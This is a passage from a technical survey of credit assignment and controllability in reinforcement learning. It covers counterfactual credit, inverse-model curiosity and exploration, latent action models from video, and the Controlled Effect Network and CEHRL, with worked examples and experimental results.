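Comparing COMA with the other central critic shows the effect of the baseline. COMA won more often in all four battles, though the difference was within the margin of error in the battle with three marines. In the last battle, both won less often than a simple rule under which the units advanced and attacked one enemy at a time.

Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) scores each model in a team by how much the result changes if that model is removed and the others stay the same. Some methods score single turns in a conversation in a similar way. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one that replaces a turn with a default and usually has a language model estimate how the conversation would have continued. The turn's score then depends on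 the default and on the model making the estimate.

### Separating skill from luck

COMA can hold teammates' actions fixed because the critic receives them as input. In other cases, the agent finds out only afterwards what else affected the result. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a girl who plays football with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins thanks to an excellent teammate.

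Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. She knew nothing about her teammate beforehand, so her baseline is 0, and after the win ordinary learning reinforces all her mistakes with a weight of 1. If she now realises that a team with such a player wins 90% of its games, she can raise the baseline to 0.8, which reduces the weight to 0.2. In general, the method judges an action by

G − V(s, Φ)

where G is the actual return, V is the expected return, and Φ is a summary of what happened later in the episode.

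The summary Φ must not contain any information about the action. Otherwise the baseline could absorb the action's effect, and the agent would attribute its successes to luck. To prevent this, a second network is trained to predict the action from the situation and Φ. The first network, which produces Φ, is trained to predict the return without improving the second network's predictions. The second network is a kind of inverse model, used here to find information that should be removed.

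In one test, the agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect apples in the second, and use the key to open a door for one point in the third. All apples in an episode were worth the same amount, either 1 or 10 points, chosen at random, which made the value of the key hard to detect. The standard algorithm needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and the new method learned much faster. When every apple was worth one point, both methods solved the task. In a simpler test with almost no randomness, the new method did worse because Φ still contained some information about the action, so the method counted part of the agent's own effect as luck.

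Another approach starts from the outcome and asks how relevant the action was to it, as *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) proposed. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, write out a ratio that methods of this kind share:

p(action | situation, outcome) / p(action | situation) − 1

If the agent picks up the key in half of all episodes but in every episode where the door opens, the result is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. The result is 0 for an action that makes no difference to the outcome.

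If the outcome is the full state at the time of the reward, it may contain traces of irrelevant actions, such as footprints, and the ratio will credit those actions. COCOA, a 2023 method by Meulemans and colleagues, instead uses a representation of the rewarding event as the outcome. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) notes that this reduces false credit.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) that these methods still fail to distinguish skill from luck. In their example, the agent's first action leads to one of two branches. The reward is 1 or 0, depending on the agent's last action on the skill branch and on a coin flip on the luck branch. An agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average on either branch, so the ordinary advantage gives the first action no credit for leading to the skill branch. Li and colleagues think the first action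 deserves credit, because an agent on that branch can secure the reward by choosing well. None of the earlier methods they tested gave the right credit to both actions.

Their own method replays the episode with different sets of actions replaced. It divides the differences in return among the actions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each player's contribution over all possible teams. If a step's state and action are unchanged, the replay keeps the recorded result. Otherwise, it draws a new one. Like the Gumbel-max model, this relies on an assumption about the noise that data can't confirm. On the luck branch, replacing the last action leads to a new coin flip, so the action looks helpful after a win and harmful after a loss. Its credit is zero only on average over many episodes.

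## What does predicting the action reveal about what an agent controls?

Causal action influence requires a forward model, which is hard to learn from images. An inverse model's task is easier because it only has to recognise the action from its results. In the small grid world, the agent's shift to the left usually identifies the action, while the spider's coin flip is unrelated to it. A network that learns to recognise actions therefore benefits from representing the agent's position, but not from representing the spider. Researchers have used this to filter out distractors, but it can also remove things that the agent controls.

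### Curiosity that ignores the leaves

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, wanted to reward an agent for reaching situations it could not yet predict. If the agent has to predict pixels, this reward can trap it. An agent watching leaves in a breeze will never predict where each leaf goes, so it keeps earning reward for watching them. Their method avoids this with three networks:

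1. An encoder turns each observation o into a list of features φ(o).
2. An inverse model predicts the action from the features before and after the step. Its errors train the encoder.
3. A forward model predicts the next features from the present ones and the action.

The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error,

(η/2) ‖predicted φ(o′) − φ(o′)‖²

where η sets the size of the reward. If the features leave out the leaves, the leaves can't cause errors.

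The main test was a maze of nine rooms in the 3D game Doom, with a reward only for finding a vest. When the agents started 350 steps from the vest by the best route, an agent without curiosity never found it, and neither did one whose curiosity was based on predicting pixels. An agent whose curiosity used the inverse model's features learned to find the vest every time in two of three runs. In another test, white noise replaced 40% of the image and the vest was 270 steps away. The agent with the inverse model's features got a perfect score, while the pixel version, which had solved this task without the noise, did much worse.

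Pathak and colleagues say that good features should also cover things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. Training an inverse model doesn't encourage this, because an approaching car usually doesn't help identify the agent's action. If the spider in the grid world could bite, its position would matter to the agent but still reveal nothing about which way the agent had moved.

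The filter also doesn't remove randomness that the agent triggers itself. When the box sticks, the agent stays where it is, so the outcome appears in the feature the inverse model needs. No forward model can predict whether the box will stick, so the agent could keep earning curiosity reward by pushing it.

### Counting places in Atari games

Another way to encourage exploration is to reward an agent for reaching places it has rarely visited. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used an inverse model to find the player's character on the screen. The model divides the image into patches. For each patch, one small network gives every action a score e, based on the patch's features and how they have changed, and another gives the patch an attention weight α. The prediction is

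p(action) = softmax(Σ αᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

where the weights sum to 1 and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To predict well, the model has to put its weight on patches that give the action away, usually those showing the character. The patch with the highest weight serves as the agent's location, and the agent receives a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to that location.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, this method raised a standard algorithm's score from 13 to 6,635. A version that also used information from outside the screen images scored 6,600, so the learned location was good enough there. In Venture and Private Eye, the extra information raised the score roughly fivefold. With a stronger learning algorithm, the method scored over 11,000 in Montezuma's Revenge.

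In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent in a busy city could see endless new scenes without doing anything. Their agent encodes each observation with an inverse model and stores the features in a memory that starts empty in every episode. It again earns a bonus of about 1/√n, but exact repeats are rare, so n is a soft count. Each of the most similar stored states adds between 0 and 1 to it. A second factor multiplies the bonus by up to 5 for observations unusual across the whole of training. The agent scored 8,400 on average in Pitfall!, where no earlier algorithm had scored any points without demonstrations or hand-made features.

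These scores were records at the time but no longer are. They are also weak evidence of what inverse models miss, because in most Atari games the player controls little besides the character.

### Why a pushed box can go unnoticed

Corcoll and colleagues argue that inverse models should work well for the agent itself but may not learn to track objects it moves. If an agent pushes a box, the model can predict the action from where the agent went, without using the box's movement.

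Mutual information makes this argument precise. Suppose that the agent stands beside the box and chooses at random among left, stay and right, and that the box sticks in one push out of ten.

| Whose movement | Information about the action | Information added once the other movements are known |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.42 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Box | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| Spider | 0 bits | 0 bits |

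The 0.72 bits are the box's causal action influence. But the box moves exactly when the agent moves left, so a network that already tracks the agent gains no more information about the action from the box's movement than from the spider's. Knowing that a box is there does help slightly, because if nothing moves, the chance that the agent tried to go left is 1 in 11 beside a box and zero on open floor.

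Distance makes no difference to this argument. Suppose the agent has a fourth action, which switches a lamp on the other side of the room and moves nothing. If the agent can't see the lamp, this action looks just like staying still. On open floor, with all four actions equally likely, seeing the lamp therefore adds 0.5 bits of information about the action, so a good inverse model has to use it.

*Learning to Poke by Poking* (Agrawal, Nair and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence from a real robot that poked 16 objects more than 100,000 times. A network had to work out the place, angle and length of each poke from images taken before and after it. The features it learned seemed to reflect where the objects were, although nobody had labelled their locations. Agrawal and colleagues say they can't prove that the network had learned to detect objects. If the arm's position after a poke reveals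 little about the poke, the network has to rely mainly on how the object moved.

Corcoll and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could detect changes in the environment from an inverse model's features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 for distant lights and 0.77 for pushed boxes. These scores fit the redundancy argument but don't test it cleanly, because the lights may not have been the only trace of the agent's actions. In the world with boxes, the classifier scored only 0.56 for the agent's own movement, which redundancy doesn't explain. The argument also shows only that training doesn't require the network to encode the box's movement, and a network may still encode redundant information because it is easy to pick up.

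### Walls and corridors

An inverse model also has trouble when two actions have the same result. When there is a wall to the agent's right, moving right and staying still both leave it in place, so the model can't distinguish the two actions. In an experiment by Corcoll and colleagues, an agent used the episodic bonus from Never Give Up to explore an empty room. When an inverse model supplied the features, the agent spent much of its time at walls and in corners. The researchers explain that the bonus was higher there because actions are hard to predict in those places.

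Choi and colleagues met a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where actions have no effect while the character is mid-jump. They added a term to the training loss that spreads attention more evenly over the image when the action is unpredictable.

Even where every action is easy to recognise, the features may be poor. In a long corridor of numbered squares, for example, a network can distinguish left, stay and right using only the remainder when each square's number is divided by 3. Going from remainder 0 to remainder 1 means right, going from 0 to 2 means left, and no change means stay. Squares 3, 6 and 9 could therefore have identical features, and an agent that counts visits by these features would treat a new square as familiar. Corcoll and colleagues suspected that inverse models have a similar fault and represent the same action in much the same way wherever the agent takes it.

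### Looking several steps ahead

A multi-step inverse model predicts the action at time t from the observations at times t and t + k. If the agent gets from square 0 to square 3 in three steps, its first action must have been a move to the right. If it is back on square 0 after three steps, its first action could have been any of the three available actions. Distinguishing squares 0 and 3 now helps the network predict the action.

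A longer gap between observations can also reveal that the agent controls the box it pushes. After one step, the change in the agent's own position is enough to identify the action, so the box's movement adds no information. But suppose the agent starts just to the right of the box and is back on the same square two steps later. It may have gone left and then right, gone right and then left, or stayed still twice. Its own position doesn't distinguish these cases, but if the box has moved, the first action was left.

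Efroni and colleagues provided a formal setting for such methods in 2022, the exogenous block Markov decision process. As Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, the state has a part s that responds to actions and a part ξ that changes independently:

P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ)

In the grid world, s covers the agent and the box, and ξ is the spider. "Block" means that each observation contains enough information to identify the state behind it. If the policy π depends only on s, Bayes' rule gives the ideal inverse model:

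P(a | o, o′) = P(s′ | s, a) P(ξ′ | ξ) π(a | s) / Σ_b P(s′ | s, b) P(ξ′ | ξ) π(b | s)

The factor P(ξ′ | ξ) appears in every term and cancels, so the spider is irrelevant to the best possible prediction. The same holds for longer gaps. But if the policy depends on ξ, as it did for the human player who walked the same way as the spider, ξ remains in the formula and the spider helps predict the action.

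The cancellation shows that the features can leave out ξ, but not that they will contain everything in s. Lamb and colleagues addressed this second requirement in 2022. According to *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025), Lamb's group defined a minimal state that contains everything necessary for control and nothing else, and showed that learning it requires a multi-step inverse model.

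Such guarantees depend on a long enough gap between the two states. In the middle of a very long corridor, a network given states up to ten steps apart can predict the action as well from the remainders of the agent's positions after division by 21 as from the positions themselves.

Levine, Stone and Zhang argued in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) that a longer gap isn't always enough. A regular rhythm in the environment can cause a failure. For example, a door might have two buttons whose effects depend on whether the time step is even or odd, with a screen that shows both the door and the type of step.

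| Door | Step | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Even or odd | Stays open | Closes |
| Closed | Even | Opens | Stays closed |
| Closed | Odd | Stays closed | Opens |

To identify which button the agent pressed, the network needs to distinguish even steps from odd ones only if the door was closed, so it can give an open door the same features on both. Using a longer gap between observations doesn't help, because if the agent presses buttons at random, the state of the door after two or more steps gives no information about the first press. But with these features, an agent at an open door can't work out which button would reopen the door after it closes.

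A forward model that predicts the next features would expose the gap, because pressing B at an open door would lead to one of two results. But a forward model can't train the encoder on its own because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, the features could all shrink to zero and every prediction would be correct. Training an inverse model on the same features prevents this, because it can't identify the action from features that are always zero. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses this combination to train a world model that predicts features instead of pixels. The forward model's errors also train the encoder, unlike in Pathak and colleagues' method.

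### Guessing actions from video

Videos on the web show people and robots in action but usually don't include a record of their actions. A latent action model tries to infer the actions from the images. Its inverse model compresses the change between two frames into a short list of numbers, the latent action z. Its forward model then predicts the second frame from the first frame and z. Both networks are trained to reduce the error

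‖o′ − predicted o′‖²

The trained inverse model then labels each step of the videos with a latent action, and a policy learns to imitate these actions. A small decoder then learns from a few labelled examples to translate latent actions into real ones.

A latent action model works if the agent causes nearly all the change in the video. With distractors, its latent action z describes the total effect instead of the controlled effect, because anything that helps to predict the next frame reduces the model's error. In the grid world, for example, including the spider's step in z improves the prediction. An ordinary inverse model doesn't have this problem because it learns from the true actions, so only evidence about the action reduces its error. If a video shows two moving figures, it may not even be possible to tell which of them is the agent.

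Lee and colleagues prove that distractors leak into z when both networks are linear and the distractors vary in every direction of the observation space. Only the second frame contains information about the distractor's next state ξ′, and the forward model can access that frame only through z. If z left out ξ′, adding some information about it would always lower the model's error, so every model that minimises the error has a z that depends on ξ′.

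They also demonstrated the leak in a non-linear model trained on robot videos. In each pair of videos, two different-looking robots made the same movement. They computed z from the first frame of one video and the second frame of the other, then used the forward model to continue the first video. The prediction looked like the second robot, but it would have shown the first if z contained only the action. Compared with ordinary predictions, its similarity to the first robot's next frame fell by 7.3 decibels, while its similarity to the second robot's fell by only 1.9.

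How much a distractor disturbs z depends on how often it changes and how strongly it affects the observation. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues showed in 2025 that linear latent action models encode whatever varies most between frames. Making z small therefore doesn't keep distractors out, because z may encode a large moving background instead of the action.

### What labels and masks repair

Nikulin and colleagues tested latent action models on four simulated bodies that had to run, hop or walk while background videos played, the camera shook and colours changed. They measured the quality of the latent action z by how well a linear formula could recover the true action from it. They first improved the standard method without using labels. Inferring z from frames up to ten steps apart doubled its quality. The total improvement was eightfold after they also enlarged z from 128 numbers to 8,192,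 stopped predicting pixels, and randomly shifted and rotated the training images.

The final policies improved by at most a factor of two and were only slightly better than policies that imitated the few labelled examples. The larger z contained the true action and most of the other changes in the scene, and the policy had to learn to predict all of it.

Labels helped much more. Training z to predict the true actions for about 2.5% of the data raised performance about fourfold on average, to 44% of what a policy achieved with labels for all the data. The decoder needed these same labels anyway. However, training on three of the bodies and testing on the fourth worked no better than imitating the available labels from scratch.

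Even with labels, the latent action model's features contained enough information about the background videos for a decoder to reconstruct them quite well. The features of a multi-step inverse model trained on true actions contained almost no information about the backgrounds. But its predictions were less accurate with new backgrounds, because it had learned only from the small labelled part of the data.

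Lee and colleagues prove for linear models that training z to predict a target that distractors barely affect makes z more consistent when the distractors change. The target can be the true action or the optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves. On real robot videos, predicting such a target cut the error in recovering the robot's movements from 0.419 to 0.120. In a simulated running task with strong distractors, the normalised return rose from 0.05 to 0.15 with action labels and 0.18 with optical flow, but the policies were still poor.

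*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels with a mask. Someone draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and an existing image model then traces the agent through the video. Only errors on the agent's pixels count, so encoding the background in z no longer helps. The table shows average results with distractors, scaled so that an expert scores 1.

| Training | Return in running, hopping and walking tasks | Success rate in robot-arm tasks |
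|---|---|---|
| Standard latent action model | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| With masks | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| With action labels | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Training with masks worked about as well as training with labels for the robot arm, but clearly worse for the moving bodies. The latent actions matched the true actions about equally closely under both kinds of training, so less accurate latent actions don't explain the gap. Fechner and colleagues suggest that training with labels may produce latent actions that are more reliable when the policy reaches situations outside its training data.

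The method worked even with inaccurate masks, and its latent actions were almost as accurate when 75% of the agent was hidden during training. But it still needs a person to point out the agent, and a video with several moving figures may lack that information.

The mask also brings back the problem of the pushed box. An object outside the mask adds nothing to the error, so minimizing the error doesn't directly require z to encode that object's movement. Both networks still receive the whole image and can use nearby objects as context. This setup is enough for imitation, which requires only the arm's own action, but an agent couldn't rely on z to find out which objects it had moved.

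## How does comparing alternative actions isolate what an action changed?

An inverse model can recognise a push from the agent's own movement without representing the box. Methods that compare actions instead estimate how each action changes every feature, and attribute any difference from a baseline to the chosen action. Corcoll and Vicente built this comparison into a learning algorithm called "controlled effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning" (CEHRL). Corcoll and colleagues later built it into a neural network, the Controlled Effect Network.

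### From controllable to controlled

A feature is controllable if another available action would have changed it. *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment* (Mohamed, 2021), a master's thesis on the Controlled Effect Network, gives the example of an agent with a box directly to its left. The agent can go left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. Only "left" moves the box, so the box is controllable even if the agent stays still.

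People are selective about what they call a cause. A forest fire started by lightning also needs oxygen, but people blame only the lightning because oxygen is normally there. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) adds normality to the formal definition of actual causation, so that one event can be more of a cause than another. Corcoll and Vicente therefore subtract the normal effect, as a baseline, from the total effect.

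The result depends on what counts as normal. CEHRL uses the mode, the most common effect across all actions, while the Controlled Effect Network uses the mean. If "left" moves the box by −1, the two baselines give these results:

| Action | Box's total effect | Controllable? | Controlled effect (mode) | Controlled effect (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | Yes | −1 | −0.8 |
| Right, up, down or stay | 0 | Yes | 0 | +0.2 |

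The mode is 0, because the box stays still after four of the five actions. The mean is −0.2, so subtracting it gives "left" an effect of −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 and gives every other action a spurious effect of +0.2, even though the box hasn't moved. In this example, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 on the size of the effect would remove the spurious ones. If a spider walks one square left whatever the agent does, both baselines are −1, so its controlled effect is zero.

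The subtraction can also attribute an effect to doing nothing. In an example from Corcoll and colleagues, a bomb is about to go off, and the agent loses health if it goes left or stays but not if it goes right. Suppose that up and down are safe too and that the blast costs one point of health. Staying then has a controlled effect of −1 if we subtract the mode across the five actions, and −0.6 if we subtract the mean. The explosion cancels out because it happens whichever action the agent takes.

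### The advantage is the same subtraction

Reinforcement learning already uses this subtraction to judge actions by their return, in the form of the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Corcoll and Vicente interpret it as the causal effect of the action on the return, with V as the normal outcome. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, interpret it the same way and define the effect of an action on any quantity X as

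E[X | s, a] − E[X | s]

where E stands for the average value. If X is the return, this is the advantage. If X is the box's movement, it is the controlled effect with the mean as the baseline.

Pan and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses "up" for one point or "down" for none at each step, and no choice affects later steps. Suppose the agent picks each action half the time, nine more steps follow this one, and later rewards count in full. The action values are then 5.5 for "up" and 4.5 for "down", and both include 4.5 points expected from later steps. V is 5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The later points cancel out, as the spider's step did, so the advantages stay the same if the agent changes how it acts in later steps.

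Controlled effects with the mean as the baseline always average to zero under the policy, just as advantages do. In the box example, 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. If one action has an effect, at least one other must therefore have an effect of the opposite sign, so the spurious effect on the motionless box is unavoidable with this baseline.

A formula in Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, explains why the push gets −0.8 instead of −1. If the policy π takes action a with probability π(a | s), then

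advantage of a = (1 − π(a | s)) × (Q(s, a) − average Q of the other actions)

where the average is weighted by how often the policy takes each of the other actions. The same formula holds for the box's movement. "Left" makes up a fifth of the actions, so its effect is 0.8 × (−1 − 0) = −0.8. An action counts towards its own baseline, so the more often the agent takes it, the smaller its measured effect.

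If the agent went left 90% of the time, the push would get only −0.1 and staying still would get +0.9. Suau shows that shrinking the values of frequent actions helps in training, because it stops them from dominating the updates and turning into bad habits. It is less useful for finding out what moved the box, because staying still would now appear to have a larger effect than pushing.

### Controlled effects as goals

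Corcoll and Vicente use controlled effects to divide long tasks into manageable parts. Their grid world contains a ball, a chest, a target square and a "demon" that moves on its own. The agent receives a list of objects with attributes such as position and colour, so it doesn't have to find them in an image. A forward model learns to predict the total effect of every action. Their method, CEHRL, rounds these effects to whole numbers, then takes their mode and subtracts it from each.

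Three more networks use the resulting controlled effects. A generative model learns which controlled effects occur and produces examples of them. A low-level policy learns which actions bring about a given effect. A task policy decides which effect to aim for next. The agent first explores without any reward from the environment:

1. The generative model proposes 20 effects, and the agent picks one at random as its goal.
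2. The low-level policy acts until the controlled effect of a single step matches the goal, or until it has used about 50 actions. It receives a reward of 1 for a match and a penalty of 0.02 for every other step.
3. The effects that occurred along the way become training data for the generative model, which can then propose them as goals.

Effects are easier to learn as goals than states are. In an endless corridor, a model that proposes states would have to learn infinitely many, but a step forward is the same effect everywhere. The agent can also build on effects it has already learned. An agent that knows how to pick up the ball is more likely to drop it in the chest by chance. Over 500,000 steps, an agent that pursued random effects achieved the harder effects almost three times as often as an agent that took random actions.

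Most steps only move or turn the agent, so rare effects could make up too little of the training data. CEHRL therefore prioritizes rare effects when it chooses past steps to learn from. It also stores a second copy of each step, with the effect that occurred as its goal in place of the original, so the low-level policy learns from failed attempts too.

CEHRL learns a rewarded task by training only the task policy and keeping the other networks fixed. This policy estimates the return of each proposed effect and picks the one with the highest estimate. In the hardest task, it might need to choose only three effects (pick up the ball, put it in the chest, go to the target), while an ordinary agent has to learn the value of every action along the way.

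A standard algorithm learned to reach the target, alone or while carrying the ball, but failed at the task with the chest. CEHRL spent six hours learning effects, then learned all three tasks in about 30 minutes each. The standard algorithm needed five hours for the two easier tasks, so CEHRL was slower on those if we include the first six hours. These results come from three runs per method.

Corcoll and Vicente also tested whether the subtraction itself helps. They trained agents to pick up the ball, using either controlled or total effects as goals. When the demons stood still, total effects worked better because they don't require a forward model and so avoid its errors. When two or three demons moved, the agent with total effects never learned the task, while the agent with controlled effects did about as well as before. This is probably because total effects include the demons' movements.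 A goal might be "the ball is picked up and a demon moves left", which the agent can reach only if the demon happens to move left.

### A forward model with two branches

The Controlled Effect Network works on images and doesn't need a list of objects. The total effect is the pixel-by-pixel difference between two consecutive frames. An encoder turns the present frame into a short list of features and passes them to two branches. The normal branch receives only these features, while the controlled branch also receives the action. A decoder turns each branch's output into an image of predicted changes, and the two images add up to the predicted total effect.

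If n and c are the predictions of the normal and controlled branches and e is the actual change, the training loss is

MSE(c + n, e) + α MSE(n, e)

where MSE is the mean squared error and α is a weight, usually 0.01. The first term makes the two predictions add up to the right total. The second makes the normal branch predict as much as it can without knowing the action.

If the network had only the controlled branch, it would be an ordinary forward model that outputs everything predictable in the scene, whether or not the agent caused it. If it had both branches but no second term, the split between them would be arbitrary, since adding 5 to n and subtracting 5 from c, for example, would leave their sum unchanged.

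Corcoll and colleagues compare their design to dueling networks, which have the same problem. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided a network that estimates action values into one part for the state value V and another for the advantages A. Simply adding the two parts worked poorly, so they subtracted the average over all actions b:

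Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − averageᵦ A(s, b)

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" also examines which parts of the screen influenced each part of the network in the driving game Enduro. The value part responded to the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage part hardly responded to the image when the road ahead was clear, but it responded to a car directly in front, when the choice of action mattered. The paper shows only two moments from the game, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

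A baseline can make learning faster without isolating the effect of an action. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) added a layer to action-value networks that computes a shared baseline from the network's own outputs. The layer improved overall performance across 57 Atari games, but the numbers the network stores aren't causal effects in the sense used here. In the paper's example, two actions have values of 7 and 5. The network stores 3 and 1, and the layer adds 4 to each. Under a policy that picks both actions equally often, the mean value is 6, so the advantages would be +1 and −1, not 3 and 1.

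### What the two branches learn

Only one solution minimizes the loss of the Controlled Effect Network. For a given frame, let p(a) be the share of the training data in which the agent took action a, and let m(a) be the average change after that action.

1. Whatever n is, the controlled branch does best by supplying the rest of the average change, so c(a) = m(a) − n. The only error left in the first term comes from randomness that neither branch can predict, and this error doesn't depend on n.
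2. The choice of n therefore matters only in the second term. The normal branch has to give the same prediction for every action, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average change, so n = Σᵦ p(b) m(b).
3. Substituting this into step 1 gives c(a) = m(a) − Σᵦ p(b) m(b).

The normal branch thus learns the average effect under the policy that collected the data, and the controlled branch learns how each action's effect differs from that average. If the policy chose all actions with equal probability, the controlled branch learns the mean-based controlled effect from the box example. Corcoll and colleagues collected 500,000 steps with a random policy for their main experiments.

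Wang and colleagues' subtraction gives every action the same weight regardless of the training data, but it requires a separate output for each action. The Controlled Effect Network receives the action as an input and doesn't need to list the alternatives. It could therefore handle continuous actions such as steering angles, although Corcoll and colleagues tested it only with discrete ones.

Squared error trains the normal branch to predict the mean outcome. The box moves after only one of the five actions, so the best prediction contains a fifth of the change that a push would cause. On the screen, this looks like a faint copy of the box on the next square. If the agent doesn't push, the controlled branch has to cancel out the faint copy, which produces the spurious +0.2. Mohamed says the normal branch should ideally leave the box where it is, because the box stays still after four of the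 five actions. This would be right if the branch learned the mode.

Corcoll and colleagues count a pixel as controlled if its predicted controlled effect exceeds 0.01 in either direction, while the largest change the decoder can predict is 1. This threshold is too low to remove the spurious effect completely. If a push would change a pixel by 0.3, a fully trained network would predict a controlled effect of 0.06 for that pixel when the box stays still, so the pixel would wrongly count as controlled.

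Errors of this kind appeared when Corcoll and colleagues varied α from 0.01 to 20 in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The value of α made little difference when the agent's action had changed something, but higher values gave worse results when it had changed nothing. They suspect that a high α forces the normal branch to predict too many controlled changes, which the controlled branch then has to cancel out. In the derivation above, the best solution is the same for any α greater than zero, so the effect of α in practice must come from networks that don't reach this solution, because they are too small or training stops too early.

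### Missing actions and delayed effects

Both methods need data on what happens under the alternative actions. If the agent always pushed left when it stood beside a box, the network would have no data on what happens when the agent stays still. The normal branch would learn to predict the box's full movement, leaving nothing for the controlled branch to predict, so the network would treat the movement as normal. Corcoll and colleagues therefore recommend data from a random policy. Mohamed notes that this is hard in practice because an agent that uses the network while it learns collects data with its own policy, which becomes less varied as the agent improves.

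The comparison also covers only one step. Suppose a button opens a door three steps after the agent presses it. At the step when the agent presses the button, the door would stay shut under any action, and three steps later it opens whichever action the agent takes then. The controlled effect on the door is therefore zero at every step, even though the agent caused it to open. CEHRL doesn't solve this problem, because although its agent may take many actions to reach a goal, the goal counts as reached only if the controlled effect of a single step matches it.

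Some changes also depend on events the agent can't bring about alone. Corcoll and Vicente mention a heavy box that takes two agents to move. The first agent's push has a controlled effect only if the second agent pushes too, and CEHRL has no way to plan for the second agent's help. Images are also difficult because the Controlled Effect Network identifies changes in pixels, and the agent may control such a change without controlling the object that the pixels show.

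### Skill and luck in a single step

CEHRL's formula assumes that each action has a fixed result. In a random environment, the result also depends on luck. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the example of two people who buy lottery tickets and choose their own numbers. One of them wins, but both choices had the same expected reward, so the winner's choice of numbers had no advantage. They divide the return G of an episode into three parts:

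G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ (Aₜ + γBₜ)

V(s₀) is the expected return at the start, and Aₜ, called skill, is the advantage of the action at step t. Bₜ, called luck, is the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed the same action.

The change in a single feature divides up in the same way. Suppose the agent has the five actions from before and chooses them equally often, but the box now sticks in one push out of ten and the spider moves left or right at random. The average movement of the box is −0.9 after "left" and −0.18 over all five actions. If the agent goes left, the parts are as follows:

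| What happened | Total effect | Normal effect | Controlled effect | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box moved | −1 | −0.18 | −0.72 | −0.1 |
| The box stuck | 0 | −0.18 | −0.72 | +0.9 |
| The spider went left | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The controlled effects in this table are the ones a fully trained Controlled Effect Network would predict. Applying Corcoll and colleagues' formula directly to the observed change gives a different answer. The formula subtracts only the normal effect, so the result still includes the effect of chance, and the spider's step to the left counts as an effect of the agent's action. The network avoids this mistake because neither of its branches can predict the coin flip.

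Randomness causes a different problem for CEHRL, because its forward model also predicts averages. If a push moves the box 90% of the time, the model predicts an effect of −0.9, which rounds to −1. If a push moved the box only 40% of the time, the model would predict −0.4, which rounds to 0, and CEHRL would miss the agent's influence on the box. Corcoll and Vicente suggest that generative adversarial networks, which often produce only the most common outcomes, could estimate the mode in random environments.

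The network's comparison is interventional if nothing hidden influenced both the actions and their outcomes in the data, which Pan and colleagues explicitly assume. The comparison then gives the average difference an action makes in a given situation. It doesn't give a counterfactual for one particular step, which would require comparing the actions under the same noise. Because the effect is an average, the controlled effect of a push is −0.72 even when the box sticks and the push moves nothing.

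## Do counterfactual measures find more than inverse models in experiments?

Corcoll and colleagues tested whether the Controlled Effect Network finds more of what an agent controls than models that predict the action. They compared it with Choi and colleagues' attention model and with the plain inverse model from Never Give Up. The network scored higher in most tests, but part of its advantage came from the information it received and the way the tests measured success.

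### Four test worlds

The tests used three small grid worlds and one Atari game, all as images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| World | Agent's task | What the agent can change | What moves on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | Grab a gem without touching a spider | Itself | The spider, at random |
| Clusters | Push coloured boxes to blocks of the same colour | Itself, the boxes | Nothing |
| Lights | Press buttons that switch on lights of the same colour | Itself, the buttons, the lights | Nothing |
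| Montezuma's Revenge | Find keys and treasure | Mainly its character | A rolling skull, among other things |

In each world, the network learned from 500,000 steps of random actions. The researchers trained every model three times from different random starting points.

They also needed correct answers to score the models against. In the grid worlds, they listed in advance which objects the agent could control, and counted a pixel as controlled if it changed along with one of these objects. This is safe in these simple worlds, where boxes move only if the agent pushes them. For Montezuma's Revenge, they saved the game at each step, tried every action from that point, and used the most common result as the baseline. They counted a pixel as controlled if its actual change differed from the baseline. These answers are more convincing because they come from comparing the results of different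 actions rather than from a list.

### Marking the controlled pixels

In the first test, each model had to mark the controlled pixels. The score, called F1, combines precision p, the share of marked pixels that are correct, with recall r, the share of controlled pixels that the model marks:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

A model that marks all 40 controlled pixels and 40 others has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

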